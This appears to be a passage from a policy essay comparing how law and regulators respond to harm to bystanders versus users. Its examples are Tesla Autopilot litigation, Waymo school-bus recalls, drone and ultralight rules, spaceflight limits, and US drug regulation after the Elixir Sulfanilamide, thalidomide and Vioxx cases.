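The case Tesla lost arose from an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). George McGee had Autopilot on but was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's 45 mph limit and took it to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, a parked Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. It hit the Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

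McGee admitted that he hadn't been looking and that watching the road was his job. But he said he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, put the car in park, and switched Autopilot straight back on. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did little to restrict him. Its manual reserved automatic steering for highways and limited-access roads, but the software allowed it on the two-lane country road where he crashed. After Brown's death, the NTSB had asked carmakers to prevent use on unsuitable roads.

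In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee, the driver, and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The split is much what Awad and his colleagues would expect when both a human and a machine err, but they would not expect so large an award against the manufacturer when the driver got most of the blame.

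The contrast with the earlier verdicts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the juries were answering different questions. Lee's passengers alleged a manufacturing defect, meaning that something had gone wrong with that particular car. The judge in the Benavides case threw out such a claim before trial, and the jury considered whether the whole design was unsafe. Jurors also heard suggestions that Tesla had deleted crash data, according to Marquette Law School, which may have angered them as the missing footage angered California officials. Tesla also won the Lee case even though the eight-year-old in the car had no more real choice about the risk than a pedestrian.

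A closer match is the case of Jeremy Banner, who died in Florida in March 2019 when his Tesla, on Autopilot, drove under a truck trailer. In February 2025 a state appeals court refused to let his family seek punitive damages. The family of a bystander killed in another Florida crash, within two months of Banner's, won $200 million. But the judges in the Banner case relied on Tesla's warnings and its compliance with industry standards, and Tesla can make the same arguments against a bystander.

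Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that the trial judge had upheld the $243 million Autopilot crash verdict against Tesla, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending that summer. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or cut the punitive award. Tesla says that even if it loses, a pre-trial agreement caps punitive damages at three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to $172 million. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the plaintiffs read the cap as three times all the compensation, which was $129 million. That would set the cap at $387 million and leave the award unchanged.

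Tesla has settled with both users and bystanders. In April 2024, just before trial, it settled with the family of Walter Huang, a driver killed in 2018. Fortune (2024) counted about a dozen similar cases across the country at the time. After the Benavides verdict, Tesla agreed to settle a suit over a 15-year-old who died in a vehicle that a Tesla had hit from behind, according to The Verge Today. In 2026 it settled with Story's family. That September it settled a case over a Tesla that had hit a parked emergency vehicle, according to the OECD's *Tesla Settles Fatal Autopilot Crash Lawsuit in California* (2026). Most of the terms are secret, so outsiders can't compare what Tesla paid to each group.

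### When a bystander can sue

A bystander's right to sue a manufacturer is fairly recent. In 1965 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law guide many state courts, declined to say whether strict liability for defective products covered anyone except users and consumers. *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* records that courts in Michigan and Connecticut had just extended it to bystanders, and California followed in 1969. A year later an Arizona court observed in *Caruth v. Mariani* that every state with strict liability that had considered the question had extended the rule to bystanders.

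In Florida, bystanders can prove a design defect in either of two ways. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. Or they can show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and that leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. The defect does not have to be the only cause of the injury, so McGee's carelessness did not free Tesla from liability.

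Bystanders can also sue because a manufacturer failed to warn the *user*. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida cited an earlier case in which a woman sued a paint manufacturer for not warning the painters at her workplace that mixing its paint could harm people nearby. But a manufacturer need not warn of an obvious danger, and the claim usually fails if the user never read the manual. Benavides Leon's family overcame both obstacles before trial. The judge held that a driver might not find it obvious that Autopilot would fail to avoid a collision, and that a manual available only on the car's touchscreen might be too hard to access. Had she ruled otherwise, the warning claim would have failed because of what McGee knew or neglected to read, even though no warning in his car could have reached the two people on the roadside.

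The family lost its claim that Tesla had misrepresented Autopilot. Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement. A pedestrian hit by a car usually hasn't relied on anything the manufacturer said, so a misled buyer can bring a claim that a bystander usually can't.

One Florida law favours bystanders over drivers. The statute, passed in 2023 after the Key Largo crash, bars people from recovering anything if they are more than 50% to blame for their own injuries. A driver who was 67% responsible for a crash would get nothing from Tesla for his own injuries, while a bystander could still collect Tesla's 33% share of the damages. Bystanders could therefore tend to win and drivers to lose even if jurors felt no special sympathy for bystanders.

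The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups in support of Tesla, argues that the verdict will discourage safety features. The plaintiffs said the car should have confined Autopilot to suitable roads, watched the driver with a camera, and braked for hazards outside its lane. The brief replies that none of these safeguards was standard in 2019 and that the last would make cars brake for phantom threats. The objection about phantom threats is a fair point about design. The argument that the safeguards weren't standard is weaker. The first two were rare in 2019, but General Motors had offered a Cadillac since 2017 with a system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check the driver's attention.

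### Whom do people want the car to protect?

Lawsuits and inquiries reflect legal rules as well as attitudes. Experiments isolate attitudes better, and they provide little evidence that people value a bystander's life above a passenger's.

For *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan ran six online surveys asking 1,928 Americans about a car that must either kill pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger. In one survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save just one pedestrian. So when the number of deaths was equal, most people did not want the car to sacrifice its passenger for the person outside, which is the opposite of Kauppinen's default rule.

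People were also reluctant to buy the car they thought most moral. Participants imagined riding with a family member and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. In another survey, the median was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise deaths. People may therefore dislike a law that protects pedestrians even if they think it is right.

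These dilemmas are rare, and they measure what people want a car to do, not whether people turn against it after it has killed someone. In *Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Lynn Hulse, Hui Xie and Edwin Galea asked almost 1,000 people a more ordinary question, how risky self-driving and human-driven cars seemed from different positions on the road. People thought self-driving cars were riskier than ordinary cars for a passenger but less risky for a pedestrian. A pedestrian controls neither kind of car, whereas a driver who becomes a passenger gives up some control. If people worry about losing control, automation gives users more reason to worry than bystanders.

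Hulse and her colleagues asked about cars that hardly any of their participants could have encountered. A J.D. Power survey from October 2023, reported by Smart Cities Dive, had less encouraging results. Only 27% of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi were comfortable sharing the road with one, and only 20% of all consumers were comfortable with companies testing such cars near them. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since people may be uneasy about human drivers too, but it shows that people outside automated cars won't necessarily welcome them.

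### Action without a death

Since 2025, American authorities have often acted before an automated car killed anyone, and usually over danger or obstruction to people outside it.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry after a driverless Waymo taxi drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week on the same software, so the agency thought similar incidents likely (NHTSA, 2025). Every other car in the fleet may repeat one car's mistake, whereas a human driver who passes a school bus reveals little about other drivers.

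Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' movements, and the software then wrongly classified some cars as blocking the bus they had stopped for, so the cars drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It recalled all 3,067 affected cars in December, less than three months after the first known incident. Waymo owned every car and had already updated the software, so it had no other owners to notify. Tesla's recall after Brown's death took far longer, but it covered two million private cars, and Tesla did not accept that its system was defective.

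The problem continued after the update. Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that November and asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at the start and end of the day, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB began its own investigation, which covers two incidents in January 2026. That month a Waymo also hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA (2026) opened an inquiry within days, although the child had only minor injuries. In November 2026 the agency opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) says that most of the violations came after the supposed fix. Austin had counted 19, including one in which a student was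 crossing the street, and schools in Atlanta had counted six.

Children are unusually sympathetic bystanders, and passing a stopped school bus is plainly illegal. But authorities have also acted when automated cars blocked ambulances and fire engines, which harms people less directly. In July 2026 NHTSA called on companies to stop their cars from interfering with emergency crews. Later that month Representative Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking crews, entering crime scenes or clogging junctions. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that he announced the proposal at a fire station with San Francisco's mayor, after Waymos had stalled in traffic on the Fourth of July. The mayor had welcomed Waymo onto the city's main street a year earlier.

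Since May 28, 2026, companies have needed a state permit to run automated vehicles commercially in Texas, according to Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). Texas DMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) adds that they must file a plan for dealing with emergency crews and fit their vehicles with a device that records collisions. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the rules to robotaxis that blocked first responders. The school-bus violations can't have caused the rules, because the legislature passed the law in the first half of 2025 and the software fault appeared that autumn. The permit requirement matches what the form claim predicts for imposed risks. But The Dallas Express reported that the department is unlikely to act on a complaint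 unless the driving could cause serious injury or death, so a company whose car only blocks a street may go unpunished.

The federal regulator, NHTSA, is planning new safety tests for automated cars while removing rules that slow their spread. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, plans to define the driving skills that an automated car must have and to create tests for them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The plan followed the school-bus violations and another recall, in which Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways because they had driven through construction zones at speed. NHTSA has also proposed to drop the requirement for a manual brake pedal in cars that humans will never drive, which would help Tesla launch a taxi without one, and it may drop the requirement for mirrors. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) describes these rule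 changes as part of a wider effort to modernise standards and exemptions.

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed letting driverless cars omit the brake pedal. This need not endanger pedestrians, since Morrison says the cars must still meet the same performance requirements. The greater risk to pedestrians is that more driverless cars will reach the road before NHTSA has a test of how they drive. In July, the agency was still preparing to ask for comments on the driving tests, which it hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

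## Why do drone rules protect people on the ground more than operators?

Civilian drones probably hurt the people handling them more often than anyone else, but American and European drone rules are almost entirely about protecting other people. Regulators wrote most of these rules before drones had seriously injured many bystanders, so the rules are better evidence of which harms officials wanted to prevent than of how they respond to injuries. Some of the imbalance also comes from older aviation law and from security agencies, which had their own reasons for wanting drones controlled.

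### Cut fingers

*Drone Injuries and Safety Recommendations*, by Gorucu and Ampatzidis, estimates that American emergency departments treated more than 3,700 people for drone injuries from 2015 to 2019. The paper also gives a total of 4,250, which lies outside its own margin of error. Both figures are rough because they come from only 89 patients in a sample of hospitals. Cuts made up 72% of the injuries, and 56% of injuries were to the arm or hand, mostly the fingers.

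The hospital records do not show how many patients were operators. Cut fingers suggest that most had been handling a drone, like the 31-year-old man who caught a finger in the blades while playing with his drone. But 24% of the injuries were to the head, including that of a man hit by a drone in the street. The only patient who died was electrocuted while trying to get a drone off a power line with a metal pole.

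Children's injuries look different. Khan and Brown (2021), in *Recreational Drone-Related Injuries in Children*, found 26 injured children in the same hospital database between 2010 and 2019. Drones hit 17 of them, and 15 had head or face injuries. Seven others hurt themselves chasing a drone or trying to get one down from a tree or roof. Some of the 26 were plainly bystanders, including a 21-month-old hit in the eye by a drone.

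Deaths from drones are rare. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, counted one death and one serious injury in 2023, both at model aircraft clubs, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA publishes new data on serious drone accidents and incidents*. The man who died was a pilot, but someone else's 8 kg model struck him. He had chosen to spend time around model aircraft, so he was less of a bystander than a passer-by would have been.

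Injured operators rarely ask for new rules. After a 60-year-old man's own racing drone cut his eye, he said he did not want the accident to "cause a demonisation of drones", OT's *60-year-old man suffers scleral laceration in drone accident* (2021) reported. *DJI Ultralight Mini 2* (2025), from Britain's air accident investigators, the AAIB, reported that police confiscated a drone after it flew over a British crowd and cut the forehead of a child sitting on someone's shoulders. The operator had also failed to label the drone as the law requires, so the child's injury may not have been the only reason police took it.

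### Rules about everyone else

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, has required owners to register most drones since December 2015. Since 2016 it has also required commercial operators to pass a test, keep the drone in sight and normally stay below 400 feet. Most drones must now broadcast their identity and position (remote identification). These rules help the authorities find careless operators and help aircraft avoid their drones, but they do little to protect operators from being cut by the blades.

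The 2016 rules required a waiver to fly over people unless they were under cover, in a parked vehicle or directly taking part in the operation. The last exception legally separates users from bystanders. British guidance is stricter. According to *DJI Inspire 2*, another British accident report, a person counts as "involved" only after explicitly consenting and receiving instructions on what to do if the drone malfunctions, so buying a ticket to an event with a drone overhead would not be enough.

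The European Union's rules, which took effect at the end of 2020, sort low-risk flights mainly by how close a drone may come to uninvolved people. The lightest drones, under 250 grams, may pass over individuals but not crowds. Some heavier drones must normally stay 30 metres away from people, and the heaviest must keep 150 metres from residential areas. Riskier flights need official permission. European product standards give operators some protection by requiring manufacturers to limit the injuries that propellers can cause.

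### How hard may a drone hit someone?

The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021) replaced the general ban on flying over people with four categories.

| Category | Which drones qualify | Flight over people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weight of 0.55 pounds or less, with no exposed blades that would cut skin | Allowed, but lingering over an outdoor crowd requires remote identification |
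| 2 | Injury no worse than a rigid object would cause by transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy; no exposed blades that would cut skin; no safety defects | As for Category 1 |
| 3 | As for Category 2, but with a limit of 25 foot-pounds | Never over an outdoor crowd; elsewhere the drone may only pass over people, unless the site is closed and everyone there has had notice |
| 4 | An FAA certificate that the aircraft is airworthy | As the certificate's conditions allow, with the same crowd rule as Category 1 |

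A foot-pound is the energy a one-pound weight gains by falling one foot, so the Category 2 limit is the injury a rigid one-pound weight would cause if dropped from 11 feet, ignoring air resistance. A plastic drone can hit someone with more than 11 foot-pounds and still meet the limit, because it bends or breaks on impact. In one set of tests, a Phantom 3, a popular camera drone, needed 130 foot-pounds to do as much damage to a head as a rigid object did with 11. A Phantom 3 weighs about 2.8 pounds, so it would gain 130 foot-pounds by falling roughly 46 feet.

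The FAA took the two energy limits from safety standards for debris falling from rockets. Manufacturers and researchers objected that drones are nothing like rocket debris and suggested using injury measures from car crash tests instead. The FAA replied that manufacturers could use those measures to prove that a drone complied, but that it would not accept worse injuries from drones than from space launches. EASA wanted a limit of 80 joules, compared with about 34 for Category 3. The FAA refused because Europe combined its higher limit with design requirements that the American rule lacked.

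Concern about drones hitting people is reasonable. In *Ranges of Injury Risk Associated with Impact from Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), Campolettano, Bland and colleagues flew three drones weighing 1.2 to 11 kg into a crash-test dummy and dropped them onto it. The estimated risk of serious injury reached 11.6% in the flight tests and exceeded 50% in several of the falls. They concluded that the larger models were unsafe to fly over people but that some smaller drones would probably be safe.

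The 2021 rule loosened the law, although it has many protections for bystanders. By September 2020, the FAA had granted 175 waivers for flights over people, and no waiver holder had reported injuring anyone on the ground. The FAA expected the change to save a net $688 million over ten years. If injuries to bystanders lead to stricter rules, a record without such injuries should make it easier to relax them, as it did here. But operators who had applied for waivers were probably more careful than most.

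### Closed airports and lights in the sky

The events that did most to tighten drone policy injured few or no people. In December 2018, reports of drones near the runway closed London's Gatwick Airport for much of three days, disrupting about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Police never identified a culprit, and no photograph confirmed that there had been a drone. By March 2019, the government required permission to fly a drone within about 5 km of an airport, up from 1 km.

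The Gatwick closure was a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that moves a problem up the political agenda. It made British officials act faster on a danger that already worried them. Eleven months earlier, the Civil Aviation Authority had published *Drone Safety Risk* (2018), an assessment of what drones could do to aircraft, and the 1 km restriction dated from that July.

Airline passengers are users of the plane but bystanders to a drone that hits it, and a collision could kill hundreds of them. Collisions so far have been much less serious. Scientific American reported that a hobbyist's drone hit an Army helicopter over Staten Island, New York, in 2017, at an altitude of about 150 metres. The helicopter landed safely. In January 2025 a drone put a hole in the wing of a plane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. Nobody was injured, but the plane could not return to the fires for several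 days.

Reports of near misses are hard to interpret. Drones accounted for nearly two-thirds of reported near misses with airliners taking off or landing at the 30 busiest American airports in 2024, according to an Associated Press count cited in *Drones Cause Two-Thirds of 2024 Near-Misses at US Airports* (Goytia, 2025). These are pilots' reports, and pilots can mistake what they see. In 2017 the Academy of Model Aeronautics, a hobbyists' group with an interest in a low number, examined 1,270 drone sightings published by the FAA and counted only 44 as close calls, according to Popular Science's *96 percent of pilot-reported drone sightings are totally benign*.

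In November and December 2024, thousands of people in and around New Jersey reported mysterious drones at night. Federal agencies received more than 5,000 tips and concluded that people had seen lawful drones, planes, helicopters and stars. The FAA nevertheless banned drone flights over parts of the state for a month, at the request of federal security agencies. That December, senators tried to give local police the power to bring drones down, but Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked the bill. Congress gave that power to trained state and local officers a year later, six months before the United States co-hosted the football World Cup. The sightings strengthened the case for the law, but federal officials had been asking for wider powers since 2022.

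Privacy and noise have had less effect on national rules. The FAA treated privacy as outside its job when it wrote the 2016 rules, so American states passed their own laws. In Kentucky, a man shot down a drone over his garden in 2015, and a local judge dismissed the charges. *Drone incidents and misuse* (Jackman and Hooper, 2023) explains that British operators can face data protection law as well as aviation law. Complaints about noise have mattered most locally. The mayor of College Station, Texas, objected in 2024 to Amazon's plan for more delivery flights, and the company left the city the next year. The FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes how residents can also comment when the agency reviews a project's environmental effects.

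Fear of drones has not stopped regulators from allowing more of them. In August 2025 the FAA proposed to let companies routinely fly drones beyond the operator's sight, which had required individual permission (General Aviation News, 2025). *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) argues that the change could transform deliveries, inspections and emergency response if the safety arrangements are right. *The Great Drone Debate* (Daleo, 2026) describes the dispute over those arrangements. Many private pilots objected that drones would often have the right of way over crewed aircraft that were not broadcasting their position. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule was still under federal review in early December 2026.

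### Letting people risk their own lives

Drone injuries are a poor test of whether the law gives bystanders more weight than users, because the worst likely harm to bystanders is so much greater. An operator may need stitches, while a collision with an airliner could kill many people. Ultralight aircraft and private spaceflight are better tests because the user can easily die. In both cases, American law explicitly lets willing participants take that risk while protecting everyone else.

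An ultralight is a very small recreational aircraft. A powered one must weigh less than 254 pounds, carry no more than five gallons of fuel and have only one occupant, according to USUA's *FAR 103 Preamble* (1982), which reproduces the FAA's explanation of the rules. Flying one requires no pilot's licence or airworthiness certificate. In its guidance, the FAA makes operators responsible for their own safety and says the rules exist to protect "those not involved in the sport". The underlying assumption, according to National Academies' *Ultralights*, is that anyone who chooses to fly one has weighed the dangers. This resembles the doctrine of assumption of risk, which courts apply after an accident, but the FAA applies the idea beforehand.

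Ultralight rules protect people other than the pilot mainly by limiting where ultralights may fly. Pilots may not fly them over congested areas or outdoor crowds. Ultralights may also carry only one person, so no passenger has to rely on an unlicensed pilot's judgement. Some pilots ignored the restrictions, and by 1985 reports of ultralights in restricted airspace and in commercial use had led the NTSB to review the rules in *Safety Recommendation(s) A-85-11 through -14* (1985). Nobody was collecting accident data systematically, so it was hard to judge whether the light regulation was working.

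For spaceflight, the FAA sets numerical limits on the danger to the public. The expected number of people killed or seriously injured must not exceed 1 in 10,000 per launch, and no individual may face a risk above 1 in a million. The expected number is the sum of every exposed person's probability of being hurt, so 100 people who each faced a one-in-a-million risk would together reach the first limit.

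There is no such limit for passengers. The company must tell them in writing about the risks and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and they must consent in writing. Britain's safety regulator, by contrast, does set a limit for workers, though it is ten times looser than the one for the public. The law on spaceflight protects the public in advance but allows passenger protections mainly after something has gone wrong. FAA's *Human Space Flight* states that Congress has barred the agency from regulating the safety of people on board, with few exceptions, until January 1, 2028. According to Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, one exception allows the agency to restrict a design or practice that has already caused a serious or fatal injury, or contributed to an event that posed a high risk of one.

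In 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight, killing one crew member and injuring another, but Congress still extended the ban on passenger-safety rules the next year. Both were professional test pilots, so the public may have seen the death differently from a customer's. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* reports that, as of May 2025, no commercial human spaceflight had killed a paying passenger or a member of the public, so Congress has not yet had to decide whether to keep the ban after either kind of death.

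Congress wanted to give the industry time to learn, as well as to respect passengers' choices. In a report to Congress, the FAA describes the delay as a "learning period" for the industry without significant government oversight. The exemption covers people who knowingly seek out an unusual risk. Airline passengers also choose to fly, but the FAA certifies their planes and licenses their pilots because an ordinary traveller has neither the knowledge nor the wish to judge whether a plane is safe.

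### Did drones simply inherit the rules?

A rival explanation is that the law classed drones as aircraft, so they came under an existing system of strict rules. The FAA had a legal duty to protect people and property on the ground long before hobbyists could buy a drone. On this view, regulators didn't need public anger or a string of injuries to restrict flights over people.

The existing system explains why the rules came early, but not why they focus on people on the ground. Commercial UAV News' *The Promise and Potential Dangers of the Uncrewed Aviation Industry* argues that threats to these people were not a big part of the FAA's safety agenda before 2016. Most aviation rules aimed to keep the people on board alive, which also protected people below because a plane that doesn't crash rarely hurts them. A drone has nobody on board, so the FAA had to consider people on the ground separately.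 The FAA could also regulate an aircraft lightly when most of the danger fell on its pilot, as it did with ultralights.

Security agencies also had a large influence on drone rules. In 2012 Congress told the government to consider threats to national security as well as hazards to the public when deciding which drones could fly safely. The committee that planned remote identification had to consider the needs of police, homeland defence and national security agencies. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made drone models to protect national security, not to protect people from falling drones.

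Security concerns cannot explain the limits on injury or the ban on exposed propellers, because these rules do nothing to stop spying or terrorism. The FAA had planned to let the lightest drones fly over people with exposed propellers. Two airline pilots' organisations objected that low weight alone would not prevent injuries, and other commenters warned about eye damage. The FAA agreed and added the ban, predicting that lighter, stiffer materials would make small drones faster and their blades more dangerous.

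## Why did drug regulation grow out of harm to patients?

Drugs are the strongest counterexample to the bystander hypothesis, because Congress built much of the drug approval system after medicines had hurt people who took them. American law lets an adult fly an uncertified ultralight or ride in an uncertified spacecraft, but she generally can't buy a new prescription drug, even if she accepts the risk, until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has found it safe and effective. Very few agencies can keep a product off the market this way, as Carpenter points out in *Reputation and Power* (2007).

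| Drug | Harm | Law that followed | Main new requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 105 deaths | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | Companies must show that a drug is safe before selling it |
| Thalidomide, late 1950s to early 1960s | 8,000 to 10,000 children with birth defects worldwide, 17 of them American by the official count | Kefauver-Harris Amendments, October 1962 | Companies must also prove that a drug works; the FDA oversees trials; trial patients must give informed consent |
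| Vioxx, 1999 to 2004 | 28,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, by one scientist's estimates | FDA Amendments Act, September 2007 | Companies must do more to study and manage risks after a drug goes on sale, and must publish trial results |

### Forty-seven pints of elixir

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that doctors had used safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance and shipped it across the country. No law required a safety test. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that the mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children.

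*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the FDA sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the rest of the elixir. They recovered all but 47 pints of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made. The FDA could legally seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that the product contained alcohol, and it could not have seized them if Massengill had called the product a "solution".

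Congress had been arguing about a new drug law since 1933. The economist Marc Law notes that none of the bills it considered before the deaths would have made companies get approval before selling a drug. The Act that President Roosevelt signed eight months after the first reports included that requirement. The disaster therefore changed the content of the law as well as its timing. The new requirement closely fit what had gone wrong, since a few simple animal tests would have exposed the poison.

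Everyone who died had taken the elixir, so this is a clear case of harm to users leading to a strict law. But earlier harm to users had not been enough to produce one. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, reminded the public that dinitrophenol, another drug, had been killing and blinding people for years and was still doing so. The elixir, by contrast, killed more than 100 people in about two months, many of them children with sore throats.

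It also mattered which users had died. According to Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's book, newspapers at first played down the story as one about Black southerners taking the elixir for venereal disease. That changed when the Secretary of Agriculture handed out photographs of a six-year-old white girl whom it had killed.

### Thalidomide's two kinds of victim

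In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that also seemed to relieve morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the FDA, sent the application back because its evidence looked more like testimonials than clinical data. Early in 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that the drug could damage nerves in the hands and feet. Kelsey had studied how drugs cross the placenta, and she asked Merrell to show that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. Late that year, doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked the drug to babies born with stunted or missing limbs.

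Nobody had warned the mothers, so they were users whose consent was defective, and their children were bystanders. Thalidomide also injured users directly. Time's *Drugs*, written seven years later, reported that about 5,000 adults were thought to have permanent nerve damage. West Germany alone had at least 3,184 surviving children with deformities, and about as many had died.

Doctors discovered that thalidomide damaged patients' nerves before they discovered that it injured children exposed in the womb. The nerve damage made Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, more cautious, but the drug stayed on sale in Germany. The manufacturer withdrew it as soon as the injuries to children became public. Because the same drug caused both harms, this comparison supports the hypothesis that people react more strongly to harm to bystanders than to harm to users, although missing limbs are also more severe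 and more visible than nerve damage.

Few of the children were American. FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview with the agency's historian John Swann, puts the number at about 17. In about seven cases, the parents had brought the drug from abroad. The other cases came from Merrell's supposed clinical trial, in which more than 1,000 doctors gave thalidomide to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women. But US Thalidomide Survivors (2023), a group seeking compensation, says that 100 to 200 American survivors are alive today. It adds that doctors usually didn't tell patients the drug was experimental, so most victims did not learn for decades what had injured them.

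### A law about something else

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because he thought its prices were too high. Manufacturers and the American Medical Association fought his 1961 bill, and the White House did not support it at first. With the bill in trouble, Kefauver and his staff leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to the Washington Post, which put it on the front page in July 1962. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* describes the article as a tale of tragedy for Europe and triumph for the United States.

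Both houses passed a revised bill unanimously that October, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. By then Congress had removed most of the provisions meant to lower prices, as *Orphans in the Market* notes.

The 1962 law's main new requirement was proof, from well-controlled trials, that a drug works. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, and Wardell and Lasagna conclude in *Regulation and Drug Development* that the new requirements "would not have prevented a thalidomide-type tragedy". More animal testing might not have helped either. According to *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals. Frances Kelsey of the FDA had already kept the drug off the American market under the 1938 Act, but the Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide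 Disasters* notes that the agency was still reviewing it when the news broke and might eventually have approved it.

Wardell and Lasagna are right about proof of effectiveness, but too sweeping about the rest of the law. Most of the American children in the official count were injured through a trial, and the amendments made companies submit their trial plans to the FDA, which could stop a trial it thought unsafe. The amendments also required patients' informed consent. If these rules had been in force in 1960, Merrell would have found it much harder to distribute an untested sedative through 1,000 doctors. The amendments also ended a dangerous rule in the 1938 Act that let a company start selling a drug if the FDA failed to act on its application within 60 days.

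Thalidomide better explains why Congress acted in 1962 than why it required proof of effectiveness. That requirement came out of Kefauver's hearings, where a former drug company executive testified that some products didn't work. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, says the law's primary aim was to stop patients from wasting money, and doubts that it would have passed without thalidomide.

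Peltzman also argued that patients lost more than they gained. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as drugs from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. He blamed the amendments for the entire fall and estimated that they cost patients as much as a 5 to 10% tax on medicines. Law reports that a later economist, Peter Temin, thought much of the decline came before 1962, but that more recent research supports the view that FDA approval has reduced the supply of new drugs. If Peltzman is right, the law harmed users too, but the public and lawmakers can't identify the patients who died because nobody developed a drug they needed.

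### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx probably killed far more Americans than the elixir did, but Congress took longer to respond and did less. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, an FDA safety scientist told senators that the drug had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, and that 30 to 40% of those affected had probably died, which implies 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. Graham, a critic of his own agency, estimated the number of cases by applying the risks in two company trials to the whole country. His own study gave a lower estimate of nearly 28,000 cases. Even if only 30% of those people died, the toll would be about 8,400, or 80 times the elixir's.

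By November 2000, a trial run by the manufacturer, Merck, had found five times as many heart attacks among patients taking a high dose of Vioxx as among those taking another painkiller. The FDA took about 18 months to add the risk to the label, and left it out of the "Warnings" section. Graham said the new label did not change how often doctors prescribed the high dose. Merck itself withdrew the drug in September 2004.

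The law came three years later, and its main cause was a funding deadline rather than Vioxx. The FDA's power to collect the drug company fees that fund its reviews was about to expire. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (P.L. 110-85)* (2010) calls the renewal of these fees the "primary impetus" for the Act. According to the Congressional Record, a supporter warned during the Senate debate that without the bill, more than 2,000 FDA employees would be told the next day that their jobs were ending.

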